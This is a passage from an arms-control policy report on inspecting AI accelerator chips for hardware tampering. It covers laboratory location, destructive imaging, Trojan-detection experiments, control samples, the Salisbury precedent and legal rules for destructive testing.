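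By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each, although Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies. NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. For 600,000 chips, that would be only $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200, so these sales cannot account for the whole stockpile. On 17 November, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

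Reuters attributes Beijing's restrictions to its wish to depend less on American technology, not to any objection to the laboratory test. But Chinese regulators questioned NVIDIA in 2025 about possible backdoors in the H20, a weaker export model, so they might still distrust chips that had passed through an American laboratory. The more practical concern for an inspectorate is that replacement modules with every American permit could sit in a warehouse like the one in Hong Kong while an operator waited for its own government to admit them.

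### Pakistan's centrifuge parts

Pakistan's decision in 2005 to send centrifuge parts to the IAEA is a closer precedent for moving sensitive hardware to an inspectorate's laboratory. Inspectors had found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, and Iran claimed they had arrived on second-hand equipment from abroad. The equipment came through the network of the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan. To test Iran's explanation, the IAEA needed to compare the particles with uranium on parts from Pakistan.

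Pakistan had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had no duty to help. It refused to give foreign investigators direct access to Khan, but in May 2005 it sent parts from old centrifuges to the IAEA in Austria, where staff took swipe samples. According to press reports from the time, Pakistani experts accompanied the parts and took them home afterwards. Pakistan and the IAEA do not appear to have published their terms, so it is uncertain how closely the experts supervised the work or what limits they placed on it.

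That September, the IAEA reported that the results tended, on balance, to support Iran's claim that most of the highly enriched uranium came from abroad. The agency could not yet explain all the contamination, particularly the low-enriched uranium particles.

The case shows that a government may lend secret hardware to an inspectorate if its own people can travel with it and bring it back. But the IAEA needed only surface dust, and Pakistan's parts survived the examination. A chip operator would not get its module back intact, so a promise to return it would be worth much less.

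Pakistan also chose the parts itself. This mattered less for a positive result, because a match with particles from Iran would have been difficult to fake. But Pakistan could easily have prevented a match by sending clean parts, so the IAEA would have learned little from a negative result. For the same reason, chip inspectors should choose the module themselves. Pakistan's role was more like that of a third party supplying a reference chip, which both sides accept as genuine and compare with the suspect one.

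### Where to put the laboratory

The two sides could avoid some of these legal problems by choosing a convenient country for the laboratory, but a laboratory there may not produce the most credible result.

| Laboratory's location | Journey and permits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's country | No border to cross, though US law may still apply | The host could interfere with the building or staff |
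| Inspectorate's country | The operator's government must release the module, and images sent back may need a licence | The operator may fear an invented result |
| Neutral state | The module and both sides' experts need entry, and perhaps transit | Few suitable laboratories, and both sides may put pressure on the host |

If the laboratory were in the operator's country, the chip, its logs and the circuit images could stay there. A government with strict secrecy laws may accept no other arrangement. The inspectorate would need its own equipment, permanent access and the protections that were missing in Sochi. If the inspectorate is an international body, its headquarters could be in a third country, as the IAEA's and OPCW's are. If it is a foreign government, a laboratory on its territory would leave the operator needing similar protections.

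A neutral state would be the best choice for a serious accusation, provided that it has the equipment and both sides regard it as neutral. Such a state could be difficult to find. In July, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) exempted government agencies of the United Arab Emirates from the US licence requirement for advanced chips, so a state laboratory there could have received modules easily. But the same rule treated the country favourably as a trusted partner of the United States, which might make China doubt its neutrality. The inspectorate would also have to check whether the November rule left the exemption in place.

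Nuclear inspectors have sometimes analyzed samples in laboratories at the plants they inspect. The IAEA and Japan share a laboratory at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, which was built to separate plutonium from spent nuclear fuel. Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, set up laboratories at the Sellafield plant in Britain and the La Hague plant in France around 2000. With these laboratories, inspectors did not have to fly large numbers of small plutonium shipments across Europe or from Japan to Austria.

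These plants were designed to process nuclear material continuously, which justified a permanent laboratory. A single data center would rarely need a chip destroyed, and its cooling fans would disturb electron microscopes, which need a quiet room free of vibration. A joint laboratory serving all the data centers in a large country would be more realistic. It could examine routine specimens within the country, while disputed ones went to a neutral state. The inspectorate should also send a few routine specimens abroad without warning, so that staff at the joint laboratory would know their work might be checked.

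## What the laboratory does to the chip

Laboratory examiners should begin with tests they can repeat. Later steps reveal more about the chip, but each removes something that nobody can test again. The order below is a proposal based on how failure-analysis laboratories work.

### Tests that leave the module working

Examiners first photograph the module and study it under an ordinary microscope. They compare the circuit board with that of a reference module, looking for extra components, fresh solder or a relabelled package. These steps leave the module intact but reveal little about the silicon. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a survey of memory cards that all carried the same brand and capacity. Dissolving the plastic with acid revealed a great variety of chips inside.

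Electrical tests come next. While the module is still off, an examiner copies its flash memory with an external reader. The examiner then switches the module on, repeats the identity challenge, runs the chip's self-tests and records its power consumption. The results could expose altered firmware, or a chip that behaves differently from the reference. Switching the module on can change it permanently, because firmware can overwrite logs, advance counters or blow fuses. The two sides should therefore agree beforehand how many times the examiner may switch it on.

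A chip that passes every electrical test could still contain a Trojan with a very rare trigger. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* recommends such tests as a cheap routine measure, but only as a complement to physical inspection.

An ordinary X-ray machine then shows the solder joints, the outline of each die and any metal part hidden in the package. Silicon is nearly transparent to these X-rays, so the pattern of transistors does not appear. A strong dose can disturb the charges that store data in flash memory, which is another reason to copy the memory first.

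### Opening the package

A technician at the data center has already removed the heat sink. The laboratory removes any remaining lid and thermal paste, which often exposes the back of the logic die. The module could usually still run at this stage with new cooling.

Removing the memory stacks is harder to undo. The examiner has to melt or grind away the solder joints underneath them, and can then see whether anything was hidden there. Afterwards, nobody can test how the chip and its memory behave together or run a normal AI workload on the chip. The bottom die in each stack contains some logic, so an examiner who suspects the memory would have to image that die separately.

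Decapsulation frees the logic die from the package with heat, acid or a grinder, depending on the materials. The examiners can then measure the die, read its markings and compare its overall floor plan with the reference chip's, which would expose a completely different die. But the die can no longer run once it is cut off from its wiring, so this is probably the most important hold point of the examination. Both sides must have finished all their electrical tests before decapsulation starts.

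### Thinning and delayering

A die's transistors are at the surface of the silicon, under many layers of metal wiring. An examiner can work from the front, removing the wiring layer by layer to get to the transistors, or from the back, thinning the silicon to reach the transistors before the wiring. According to *In-Situ Thickness Measurement of Die Silicon Using Voltage Imaging for Hardware Assurance* (2023), working from the back has become more attractive as chips have gained more wiring layers and denser transistors.

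In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues milled away most of the silicon with a computer-controlled machine, etched off the rest with choline hydroxide, and photographed the lowest layer of the circuit. This layer contains the standard cells, the small building blocks from which designers assemble a chip's logic. The wiring above stays largely in place, so an examiner could study it later. But an image of the cells alone could miss a connection that somebody had cut or rerouted in that wiring.

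Thinning is risky because a die is not perfectly level when it leaves the factory. A grinder could cut into the transistors at one corner while still removing plain silicon at another. *In-Situ Thickness Measurement* proposes estimating the remaining thickness from how deeply an electron beam penetrates. Some of the newest manufacturing processes put power wiring on the back of the die, which would block the view of the transistors from that side.

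To work from the front, a laboratory can wear away each layer with a beam of argon ions, often helped by chemicals. RAVEN, an American research programme, used this method on chips of the 10 nm generation. Some areas wore away more slowly and kept scraps of the layer above, which someone who did not know the cause could mistake for an alteration. Examiners should check that their images of a layer are sharp and complete before they remove it, because they cannot image it again.

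### How long the imaging takes

A scanning electron microscope moves a narrow beam of electrons across the surface and builds up an image pixel by pixel. An accelerator's logic die can measure about 800 mm². At 5 nm per pixel, which puts only about three pixels across the narrowest wires, one layer needs:

800 mm² ÷ (5 nm)² = 3.2 × 10¹³ pixels

At 20 million pixels a second, imaging a single layer takes 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days. The microscope maker Zeiss (2015) used the same rate to estimate how long a single-beam microscope would need to inspect a whole wafer. If each pixel takes one byte, the images of the layer fill 32 terabytes.

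Baker and colleagues cite a figure of up to 100 layers for a modern chip, which would take about five years to image. The actual time should be shorter, because the wires in the upper layers are much wider and can be imaged with larger pixels. At 50 nm per pixel, a layer would take under five hours.

The rate of 20 million pixels a second may be optimistic, since a microscope often has to spend longer on each pixel to get a clear image. Puschner and colleagues spent about 36 hours imaging less than 1 mm² of their most advanced chip. At that speed, one layer of an 800 mm² die would take more than three years.

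Microscopes with many beams are much faster. Zeiss lists a 61-beam model with a maximum speed of 1.22 billion pixels a second, which would image the layer in just over seven hours. For a later model, the MultiSEM 706, Zeiss advertises less than two minutes for 1 mm² at 4 nm per pixel, or up to 27 hours for the whole die. A prototype with 331 beams has already imaged part of a stripped graphics processor. With such a machine, preparing the layers might take longer than imaging them. But few laboratories have one, and an inspectorate that depended on a single machine would have nowhere else to send a disputed chip.

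Imaging less of the chip also saves time. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only certain components, such as a known security module. At the same resolution, a 4 mm² security block contains 1.6 × 10¹¹ pixels per layer. Imaging each layer would take about 2.2 hours at 20 million pixels a second, and about six days even at the slower speed of Puschner and colleagues.

Baker and colleagues also describe three ways to work in parallel:

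- A laboratory could strip several copies of a chip to different depths and image all the layers at once. A chip with 100 layers would then require 100 copies.
- It could image the same layer on several chips simultaneously, because it needs several samples anyway to remove noise.
- It could divide each layer of one chip among many beams, or perhaps slice the chip at right angles to its surface and image the slices together.

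Working in parallel requires more equipment and destroys more chips. Examining several copies of a chip therefore suits a suspected factory Trojan. For a single altered module, the laboratory would have to use more beams or examine a smaller area.

### Comparing the images with a design or another chip

The images become evidence only when the examiners have something to compare them with. This can be the designer's layout file, which records where every cell and wire should be, or a set of images of a reference chip.

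A layout file covers the whole design and does not require a second chip, but it shows ideal shapes. Real features have rounded edges and small variations, so a strict comparison would flag many harmless differences. Examiners also have to line up the file with thousands of separate photographs. Puschner and colleagues had to flip and rotate their coordinates, then correct a slight distortion from stitching the photographs together.

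Images of a reference chip contain the same kinds of variation as images of the examined chip, if the laboratory prepares both chips the same way. But the laboratory must then destroy the reference chip too. If the factory put the same Trojan into both chips, the comparison would not reveal it. The reference must also come from the same revision of the design, since manufacturers sometimes change a die without changing the product's name. Otherwise, an ordinary correction could look like tampering.

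The examiners must also check that the layout implements the declared circuit. They could reconstruct the circuit from the layout, or they could rerun the software that turned the designer's description into a layout and see whether it produces the same file. Baker and colleagues warn that this software does not always give the same result twice, and that running it on a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

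### What the detection experiments found

The experiment by Puschner and colleagues is still a useful test of how well such comparisons work. They used four chips, from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm generations, which one of them had designed during his doctoral research. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that they could not add Trojans to finished chips, so the designer changed the design files instead. His colleagues then looked for differences between the files and the chips without knowing what he had changed or where.

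The files contained ten changes per chip, or 40 changes among 3.4 million cells across the four chips. In four of the ten places, the altered file showed only filler where the chip had a logic cell. In the other six, the file showed a different logic cell from the one on the chip.

| Generation | Logic cells | Area imaged | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
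|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | About 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | About 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | About 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | About 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. According to Ruhr University Bochum, a single speck or hair could cover a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip. The researchers thought a clean room and a microscope designed for chips would help.

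At the false-alarm rate for the 28 nm chip, an 800 mm² die with the same density of cells would produce about 300,000 false alarms. Checking them at one minute each would take a person 5,000 hours. An accelerator has far more cells per square millimetre, so the number could be much higher unless the software improved.

In March 2026, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* re-examined the same images to find out whether better microscopes would solve the problem. It averaged many examples of each type of cell to reduce noise, then compared the results. In every chip generation, some pairs of cells with different functions looked the same or almost the same. The 28 nm chip had the most such pairs, and the paper predicts that the problem will get worse in generations with smaller features. The original experiment had picked its replacement cells at random, but a knowledgeable attacker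 could choose ones that this kind of imaging would be unlikely to reveal.

The re-analysis's improved method found all 40 of the original changes and produced fewer false alarms on every chip except the 65 nm one. Designers could also avoid the lookalike cells. Excluding the indistinguishable pairs from a 28 nm design increased the circuit's area by only 0.013%, so an agreement could reasonably require this of future chips. For existing chips, examiners might need a more expensive kind of electron imaging that shows doping, the impurities the factory added to the silicon to control its electrical behaviour.

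These chips use much older manufacturing processes than current accelerators. NVIDIA's H100 uses a refined version of a 5 nm process, about five generations after 28 nm (20, 16, 10, 7 and 5). These numbers are now more product names than measurements, but the features have become much smaller, and manufacturers have replaced flat transistors with fin-shaped ones. An inspectorate therefore cannot use the detection rates to estimate how often it would find an alteration in an H100. A blind test on a 5 nm-generation chip with real alterations in the silicon would be much more informative.

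### Whether anyone can verify a leading-edge chip

Harack and colleagues doubt that anyone can verify a finished leading-edge chip. They know of no non-destructive technique that could image tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers. Destructive imaging could in theory reveal the whole design, but they are unsure whether it is feasible, and a state could not use the chip afterwards. They think verifying advanced chips requires both sides to cooperate during design and manufacture. That cooperation would expose trade secrets that chip companies and their governments guard closely.

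Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, partly because they would examine only a random sample of chips and, if necessary, only the components that matter most for security.

The disagreement matters less for a laboratory that has already decided to destroy a suspect module, since it does not need to return a working chip. It mainly has to decide whether a partial examination is enough. Finding no alteration in the security block would not rule out one elsewhere on the die that could bypass the block. Baker and colleagues make the related point that an inspector would have to confirm that an open-source security module really works as part of the chip and is not a decoy.

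A sensible compromise would be to image the security block and its connections to the rest of the chip at full resolution, and the remaining area more coarsely. This could support a finding that the block matches its design and that nobody has made large changes elsewhere, but not a finding that the chip contains no Trojan. Even imaging the whole chip at full resolution might not rule out a Trojan. Huang warns that changes to doping alone would be invisible to most forms of inspection, including ordinary electron microscopy.

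### Methods that spare the chip

X-ray tomography is the most promising alternative for seeing small structures. The Swiss government's *New X-ray world record* compares it to a hospital CT scan. The sample turns in the beam, and software combines the views into a three-dimensional image. No lens can focus X-rays finely enough to show a modern chip's smallest features, so researchers use ptychography. They move the beam across the sample in overlapping steps, record how the X-rays scatter, and calculate the image from the patterns.

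With this method, researchers at a Swiss synchrotron achieved a resolution of 4 nm on a commercial processor from the 7 nm generation. But according to eeNews Europe's *4nm 3d chip x ray sets world record*, their sample was less than 5 micrometres across, and they had cut it out of the processor with an ion beam, which destroyed the chip. The method was also far too slow for a whole accelerator. At their rate of 14,000 resolution elements a second, imaging an 800 mm² die would take more than 100,000 years, assuming circuitry 5 micrometres deep and elements 4 nm wide.

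In a 2025 conference paper on the same technique, Aidukas and Phillips nevertheless list imaging of fully intact dies among the advantages of X-rays. A variant called laminography suits flat objects such as chips because it tilts the sample instead of turning it edge-on to the beam. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) cites an earlier demonstration that imaged chips of the 16 nm generation at a resolution of 18.9 nm. The 2023 paper uses a neural network to make the process up to nearly ten times faster. In a dispute, both sides would also want the raw measurements, since they might disagree about whether the network had reconstructed a feature correctly.

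A synchrotron also creates a custody problem. The machine fills a building and few countries have one, so the chip has to travel to it. Huang points out that the trip there and back would expose the chip to "evil courier" attacks unless its owner carried it.

Laboratory X-ray machines avoid that journey but show less detail. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, report that commercial machines typically resolve 300 nm to 1 micrometre. Their experimental machine, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reached 75 to 80 nm on a chip of the 130 nm generation. It scanned about 1,200 cubic micrometres in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours with their previous detector. They estimate that a similar image could have been made in less than two hours.

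Scanning an 800 mm² die would take centuries, even at two hours per scan. The researchers also had to thin the chip to about 12 micrometres and coat its back with platinum, so their method is also still destructive. Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the semiconductor industry has no great option for fast, non-destructive imaging below 500 nm in its own laboratories.

Infrared imaging is much cheaper and already works on some chips without damaging them. Silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nm, so Huang shone infrared light through the back of chips mounted on circuit boards and photographed the reflections with a modified digital camera. The back of the die has to be exposed, as it is in many AI packages once the cooling is removed. The sharpest images, with a resolution of about one micrometre, showed memory blocks and other large structures but not individual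 logic gates.

Huang proposes combining these images with self-tests. A Trojan that altered the chip's logic would also need extra circuitry to fake the correct test results, and a well-designed test could make this circuitry large enough to appear in an infrared image. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* also calls infrared imaging promising when combined with scan chains, built-in circuits that let a tester read a chip's internal state. The designer would have to build suitable tests into the chip, and smaller circuits would need more demanding tests.

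On existing accelerators, infrared imaging could reveal a substituted die or a large added block, but it would miss a single cut wire. Inspectors could use it at the data center on modules that will go back into service, although the operator would have to accept the risk of removing and refitting each heat sink.

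## Split samples when a chip cannot be divided

Splitting a sample serves three purposes, and the OPCW's eight portions serve all of them. Laboratories can check each other's work by analysing separate portions. The inspected party can test its own portion if it doubts the official result, and a sealed reserve portion lets somebody repeat the analysis months later.

Each job depends on the portions being equivalent, so that a result from one holds for the others. Portions of a well-mixed liquid are almost exactly equivalent. Suppose inspectors collect 250 millilitres of water containing one part per million of a nerve agent such as sarin, a concentration that the OPCW's field instruments can usually detect. If they divide it into eight equal portions, each contains about 31 micrograms of the agent, or more than 10¹⁷ molecules, so chance differences between the portions are far too small to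 measure.

The assumption is weaker for dust, where one portion may contain the only particle of enriched uranium. It fails for a chip that somebody altered individually. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* describes a backdoor that would make a small open-source processor treat every program as if it had the highest privileges. The backdoor needs only three swapped logic cells in a 65 nm version of the processor and two in a 28 nm version. The researchers designed it but did not manufacture it. If somebody cut a die with two swapped cells into eight pieces, at least six would contain neither cell.

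### A second chip from the same batch

An inspectorate could treat two chips from one batch as two portions of one sample. This works well for a fault in the design or in the factory's masks, the patterned plates that print each layer. A die of about 800 mm² nearly fills the largest area a standard lithography machine can print at once, so every die on a wafer normally comes from the same pattern. A Trojan in that pattern should appear in the examined chip, the operator's chip and the sealed reserve. The chips should come from the same production lot, because a dishonest factory could use altered masks for only some wafers.

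If somebody tampered with one chip, a second chip is useful only as a reference, because a clean result from it neither supports nor refutes an accusation about the first.

Destroying more chips does not solve this problem. Harack and colleagues point out that even after a state has tested dozens of chips, others could still contain backdoors. They think random inspection could seriously constrain cheating that requires modifying many chips. It offers little protection if one modified chip is enough, for example because that chip can read unencrypted data from a whole group of connected chips.

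### Pieces of one chip

Two laboratories could each take half of the suspect die, but neither would repeat the other's work. Sawing the die would also destroy evidence. A cut 50 micrometres wide along a 28-millimetre die removes 1.4 mm² of circuitry, or about two million logic cells even at the density of the 28 nm chip that Puschner and colleagues tested.

Half a die contains plenty of normal circuitry for comparison. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* used 50 examples of each type of cell to learn what a normal one looks like, and most types appear far more often than that. An accelerator also repeats the same processing unit many times. A laboratory with one half could therefore judge whether a cell in images of the other half looked abnormal, but it could not confirm that the images were genuine.

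The fragments left after the examination make a better reserve. The circuit board and its flash memory can survive the examination, so a second laboratory could properly retest them for an added component or rewritten firmware. It could also re-examine any layer of the die that is still in place, because imaging a layer does not remove it. The second image may be slightly worse, since an electron beam tends to leave a film of carbon, and exposed copper corrodes unless the laboratory stores the die in a vacuum or dry nitrogen.

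### Images as the part that can be divided

Images of a chip are the closest thing it can provide to equivalent portions, because image files can be copied perfectly. A computer would hash each image as it leaves the microscope and send the hash to both sides, who could later use it to detect any change to the file. Harack and colleagues suggest using several hash algorithms in parallel when the evidence has to be extremely credible.

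A second team could feasibly repeat the analysis without another chip. On a laptop, the method in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* took about 20 hours to find the vias (vertical connections between layers) in images of the 28 nm chip. The other computing took about three hours, and manual checks took two to four. An accelerator die would need hundreds of times as much computing.

Two competent teams might still disagree about identical images. On the 65 nm chip, the original method of Puschner and colleagues raised six false alarms, while the newer method raised more than 5,000 because it misclassified bright specks as vias. The two sides should therefore agree on the analysis software beforehand, and each should be able to rerun the other's analysis.

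A matching hash does not prove that the image shows the right chip, or any chip. *Physics Informed Generative AI Enabling Labour Free Segmentation For Microscopy Analysis* (2026) describes a network that turns simulated grain patterns into pictures meant to match the style of real electron microscope images. *High-Fidelity Synthetic Transmission Electron Microscopy Image Generation Using Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2026) aims to generate synthetic images for semiconductor measurement. It notes that an older kind of generator could produce realistic pictures but often struggled with fine structural detail. This research aims to help analysts who lack enough real data, but a dishonest laboratory could use similar tools to fake an image, or could photograph a different chip.

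Both sides should therefore receive the data directly from the detector while their staff watch. The operator's representative should also be able to pick a few regions at random for the examiner to image again before removing the layer. A laboratory that had substituted images from elsewhere would then have to produce new images that matched them on demand.

### Where the examination has to stop

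A hold point is a step that may not begin until both sides have agreed. It is most useful just before the examiner destroys something, while both sides can still repeat a measurement.

| Step that needs agreement | What nobody can repeat afterwards | What both sides should have first |
|---|---|---|
| Switching on the module | Reading the flash memory exactly as it arrived | Matching copies of the contents |
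| Removing the memory stacks | Tests of the chip and its memory together | Records of self-tests and power consumption |
| Decapsulation | Electrical tests of the chip | A final signed response and a list of completed tests |
| Removing an imaged layer | New images of that layer | Complete images, repeat images of random regions and a finished analysis |

Stopping for a full day before each of 100 layers would add more than three months. For the upper wiring, the two sides could let the examiner continue once the images are sharp and the repeat images match. They could save the long stops for the transistors, the lowest wiring and anything suspicious.

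Hold points also give each side a veto, which a guilty operator could use to keep its chip intact. Anyone who objects should have to give a reason and propose another test. A neutral referee, appointed before the examination, could then decide within perhaps 48 hours.

The table below rates each substitute for a split sample. The ratings are inferences, because no inspectorate has tried these methods on AI chips.

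| Substitute | Fault shared by all units | Tampering with one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Second chip from the same batch | Good for all three jobs | Useful only as a reference |
| Halves of one die | Works if the fault is in circuits that both halves contain | Poor, because the alteration may be in only one half |
| Hashed copies of raw images | Good for checking the analysis | Equally good for the analysis, but cannot prove where the images came from |
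| Joint attendance with hold points | Helpful, though a second chip is stronger evidence | The best protection for the die |
| Fragments for a second laboratory | Helpful, though an intact chip is better | Good for the board, flash memory and remaining layers |

### Answering a false accusation

If a laboratory reports finding two swapped cells in a layer it removed a week ago, the operator can check the image hashes and ask its own experts to analyse the images. It can also review the electrical tests from before decapsulation, since a swap that changes the chip's logic might have caused a self-test to fail. However, a pass would not clear the chip if the alleged Trojan had a rare trigger.

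If the laboratory's images are false, the operator may have no way to prove it. The rules should require the laboratory to stop when it finds a suspicious feature and show it to both sides before removing the layer. The operator's expert could then watch the examiner image the feature again, and a second laboratory could examine the same die. If the laboratory first makes an accusation after removing the layer, that might justify choosing another module to examine, but it should not count as proof of a violation.

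Even an intact layer would not settle every accusation. An ordinary image from the back of the die would look the same whether or not somebody had swapped two of the lookalike cells. A laboratory should be required to have other evidence, such as images that show doping, before claiming that somebody swapped them.

### The Flashbots protocol

*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, the Flashbots workshop notes, considers how to make laboratories' claims about destroyed chips more credible. The workshop was concerned with processors that are supposed to keep data secret even from the machine's owner. A buyer could not simply destroy a few spare chips, because the manufacturer and the operator might collude, and the operator has to convince several other parties too. The notes sketch the following procedure:

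1. Somebody, presumably the manufacturer, registers every chip in a batch on a blockchain, a shared public record that is hard to rewrite. The batch may include some deliberately altered control chips. In that case the manufacturer also publishes a cryptographic commitment, such as a hash, to the list of controls.
2. A randomness beacon, a public source of random numbers that anyone can check, selects chips for examination. Whistleblowers may also nominate chips if they put down a deposit.
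3. Verifiers examine the chips and publish their results. The manufacturer then reveals which chips were controls.
4. Buyers register their interest, and the beacon assigns them chips from those that remain.

The altered chips should expose a verifier that reports every chip as clean without opening it. The notes acknowledge that the manufacturer would have to cooperate, which might create new opportunities for attack. They also say that the workshop did not produce a finished protocol.

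The notes do not settle why a verifier failed to flag a chip on the list of controls. The verifier may have been careless or corrupt, or the manufacturer may have listed a chip it never altered in order to discredit an honest verifier. Once the chip is destroyed, outsiders may not be able to tell which happened.

A verifier may also flag a chip that is not on the list. The flag could indicate a real Trojan, which the protocol is meant to find, or it could be a false accusation. The workshop suggested conducting the analysis in public, as in some vote recounts. Examining an AI chip in public would expose its design, so having vetted experts attend together is probably the closest practical equivalent.

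### Planting changes in the design file

Control chips with real alterations would be expensive, and a laboratory might learn to recognise the marks left by a focused ion beam. Ruhr University Bochum describes an experiment whose designer changed the design files instead of the chips, which suggests a cheaper control. In a real examination, an inspectorate could work with the chip designer to put ten false cells in the layout file it gives the laboratory, and send both sides a hash of the list of false cells. After the laboratory reported its results, the inspectorate would reveal the list and disregard those ten differences.

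This could also catch a laboratory that fabricates images of an unaltered chip. If the laboratory based the images on the file it had received, they would include the ten false cells, and its report would miss all ten differences. The method would fail if the laboratory obtained the true layout from someone else.

An honest laboratory would sometimes miss a planted change. If it had a 92.5% chance of finding each one independently, the rate Puschner and colleagues achieved, it would find all ten only 46% of the time. Requiring a perfect score would invalidate more than half of honest examinations. With a pass mark of seven, the same laboratory would fail about once in 200 examinations.

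Because planted changes do not show whether a laboratory reports Trojans that do not exist, the inspectorate would also need to submit an untouched chip with the correct layout, without telling the laboratory which chip was under suspicion. If the laboratory reported a Trojan in the untouched chip, that would cast doubt on its report about the suspect one.

### The control sample in the Salisbury case

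The Salisbury case shows how people can misread or exploit a control sample. In March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia were poisoned in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW for technical assistance. Four designated laboratories analysed the OPCW's samples, and on 12 April the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, a Novichok nerve agent.

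Two days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory in Spiez had found BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people. According to RFE/RL, Lavrov cited a laboratory report dated 27 March. He said the substance could be in the arsenals of the United States, Britain and other countries, but that the Soviet Union and Russia had never developed it.

The OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, answered on 18 April. The OPCW Laboratory had put 3Q, a precursor of BZ, in the control sample, according to the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). Two designated laboratories had reported finding it, and it had nothing to do with the Salisbury samples. The control had therefore worked as intended. But a reader who did not know which sample was the control could mistake one laboratory's findings for evidence against another country.

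Confidentiality made the claim harder to correct. The Spiez laboratory's spokesman declined to comment because of the laboratory's contract with the OPCW (TASS, *Swiss Spiez Laboratory 'bound to OPCW for confidentiality', says spokesperson*). Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) explains that Spiez therefore could not confirm or deny what Lavrov had said. The OPCW also withholds the laboratories' full reports from member states to protect the laboratories' identities, so outsiders could not check the OPCW's explanation.

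The British ambassador to the OPCW, Peter Wilson, raised the possibility that Russia was hacking the laboratories, according to PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent*. That October, the Dutch government announced that it had expelled four Russian military intelligence officers in April for trying to hack the OPCW's wireless network. It said they had planned to travel on to Spiez. The day after Üzümcü's statement, The Moscow Times' *Russia Dismisses Chemical Watchdog's Spy Poisoning Probe as 'Strange'* (2018) reported that Russia's foreign ministry remained sceptical of the OPCW's explanation.

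If the OPCW had given both sides a hash of the control list before the laboratories started work, each side could have checked that the OPCW had not invented the explanation afterwards. This would work even better for chips, because the list could give the exact coordinates of each planted cell. If somebody leaked a laboratory's report, the inspectorate could reveal the list and show which differences it had planted. A government that believed the inspectorate and the laboratory had colluded would still be hard to persuade.

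### How courts treat tests that consume evidence

ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Examining and Preparing Items* (2022), a US standard for evidence in criminal and civil cases, includes rules for tests that cannot be repeated. Forensic examiners should document an item's condition before doing anything to it, carry out non-destructive tests first, keep destructive testing to a minimum and use similar items instead of the evidence if possible. Whenever feasible, they should leave enough material for independent testing later.

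If a test would prevent further testing, the examiner should notify the client or the evidence's owner. The examiner should also recommend notifying other known interested parties and giving them a chance to take part, or to watch and record the work. An examiner with compelling reasons not to notify them should put those reasons in writing.

For an AI chip, the interested parties would include its designer and perhaps a cloud customer whose data might be in the module's logs. Under the ASTM standard, the examiner only has to recommend that the client notify others, so a chip agreement should require notice.

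In US civil cases, a party can ask a court for permission to test evidence destructively if the other side objects. The leading opinion is by Gesner (2006), in *Mirchandani v. Home Depot, U.S.A., Inc*, a case about a man's fall from an allegedly defective ladder. It sets out four questions:

- Is the test reasonable, necessary and relevant to proving the case of the party that wants it?
- Will the test hinder the other side's ability to present evidence, or harm its position in some other way?
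- Is there a less harmful way to obtain the same evidence?
- Are there adequate safeguards for the other side?

Judge Liman (2020), in *Bozick v. Conagra Foods, Inc.*, applied these questions to a can of cooking spray. The plaintiff said the can had exploded on her countertop and argued that the steel in its base was too thin. Conagra wanted an independent laboratory to cut the base and measure it. Liman allowed the test because it was directly relevant to Conagra's defence, the plaintiff had photographs of the can, and she had neither proposed a workable alternative nor objected to the details of the protocol. She complained that the jury would no longer see the intact can, but Liman thought that objection could apply to any destructive test.

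Photographs would not protect a chip operator as well, because a photograph taken before delayering can't show the layers underneath, so the safeguards have to include a record of the destruction. The question about less harmful alternatives is also a reason for examiners to stop once they have their answer. If the flash memory already proves that somebody disabled a safeguard, they may not need to open the die.

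US courts can also penalise a party that improperly destroys evidence, for example by letting the jury assume the evidence would have hurt that party's case. A chip agreement could adopt a similar rule. If the laboratory skipped a hold point, the referee would presume the missing layer was unaltered. If the operator deliberately damaged the module, the referee would presume the operator was hiding an alteration.

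### Who may see the images

Giving the operator copies of the raw images would protect it but also reveal much of the chip's design. This could be a serious problem for the designer, since some data center operators develop competing chips.

Each side could take home an encrypted copy of the images, while the designer and a neutral state each held part of the key. Neither side could then destroy the only copy or read its own copy alone. Experts would still view the images only at the laboratory, and each side would choose its own expert from a group vetted by the designer.

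The examiners might not need to know what every cell does. The public data from the Bochum experiment pair the microscope images with anonymised layouts that do not reveal whose cell libraries the chips used, and *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* could still compare the two. The designer of an AI chip might likewise replace cell names with code numbers. This would conceal some information, but an expert could probably still work out a lot from the wiring.

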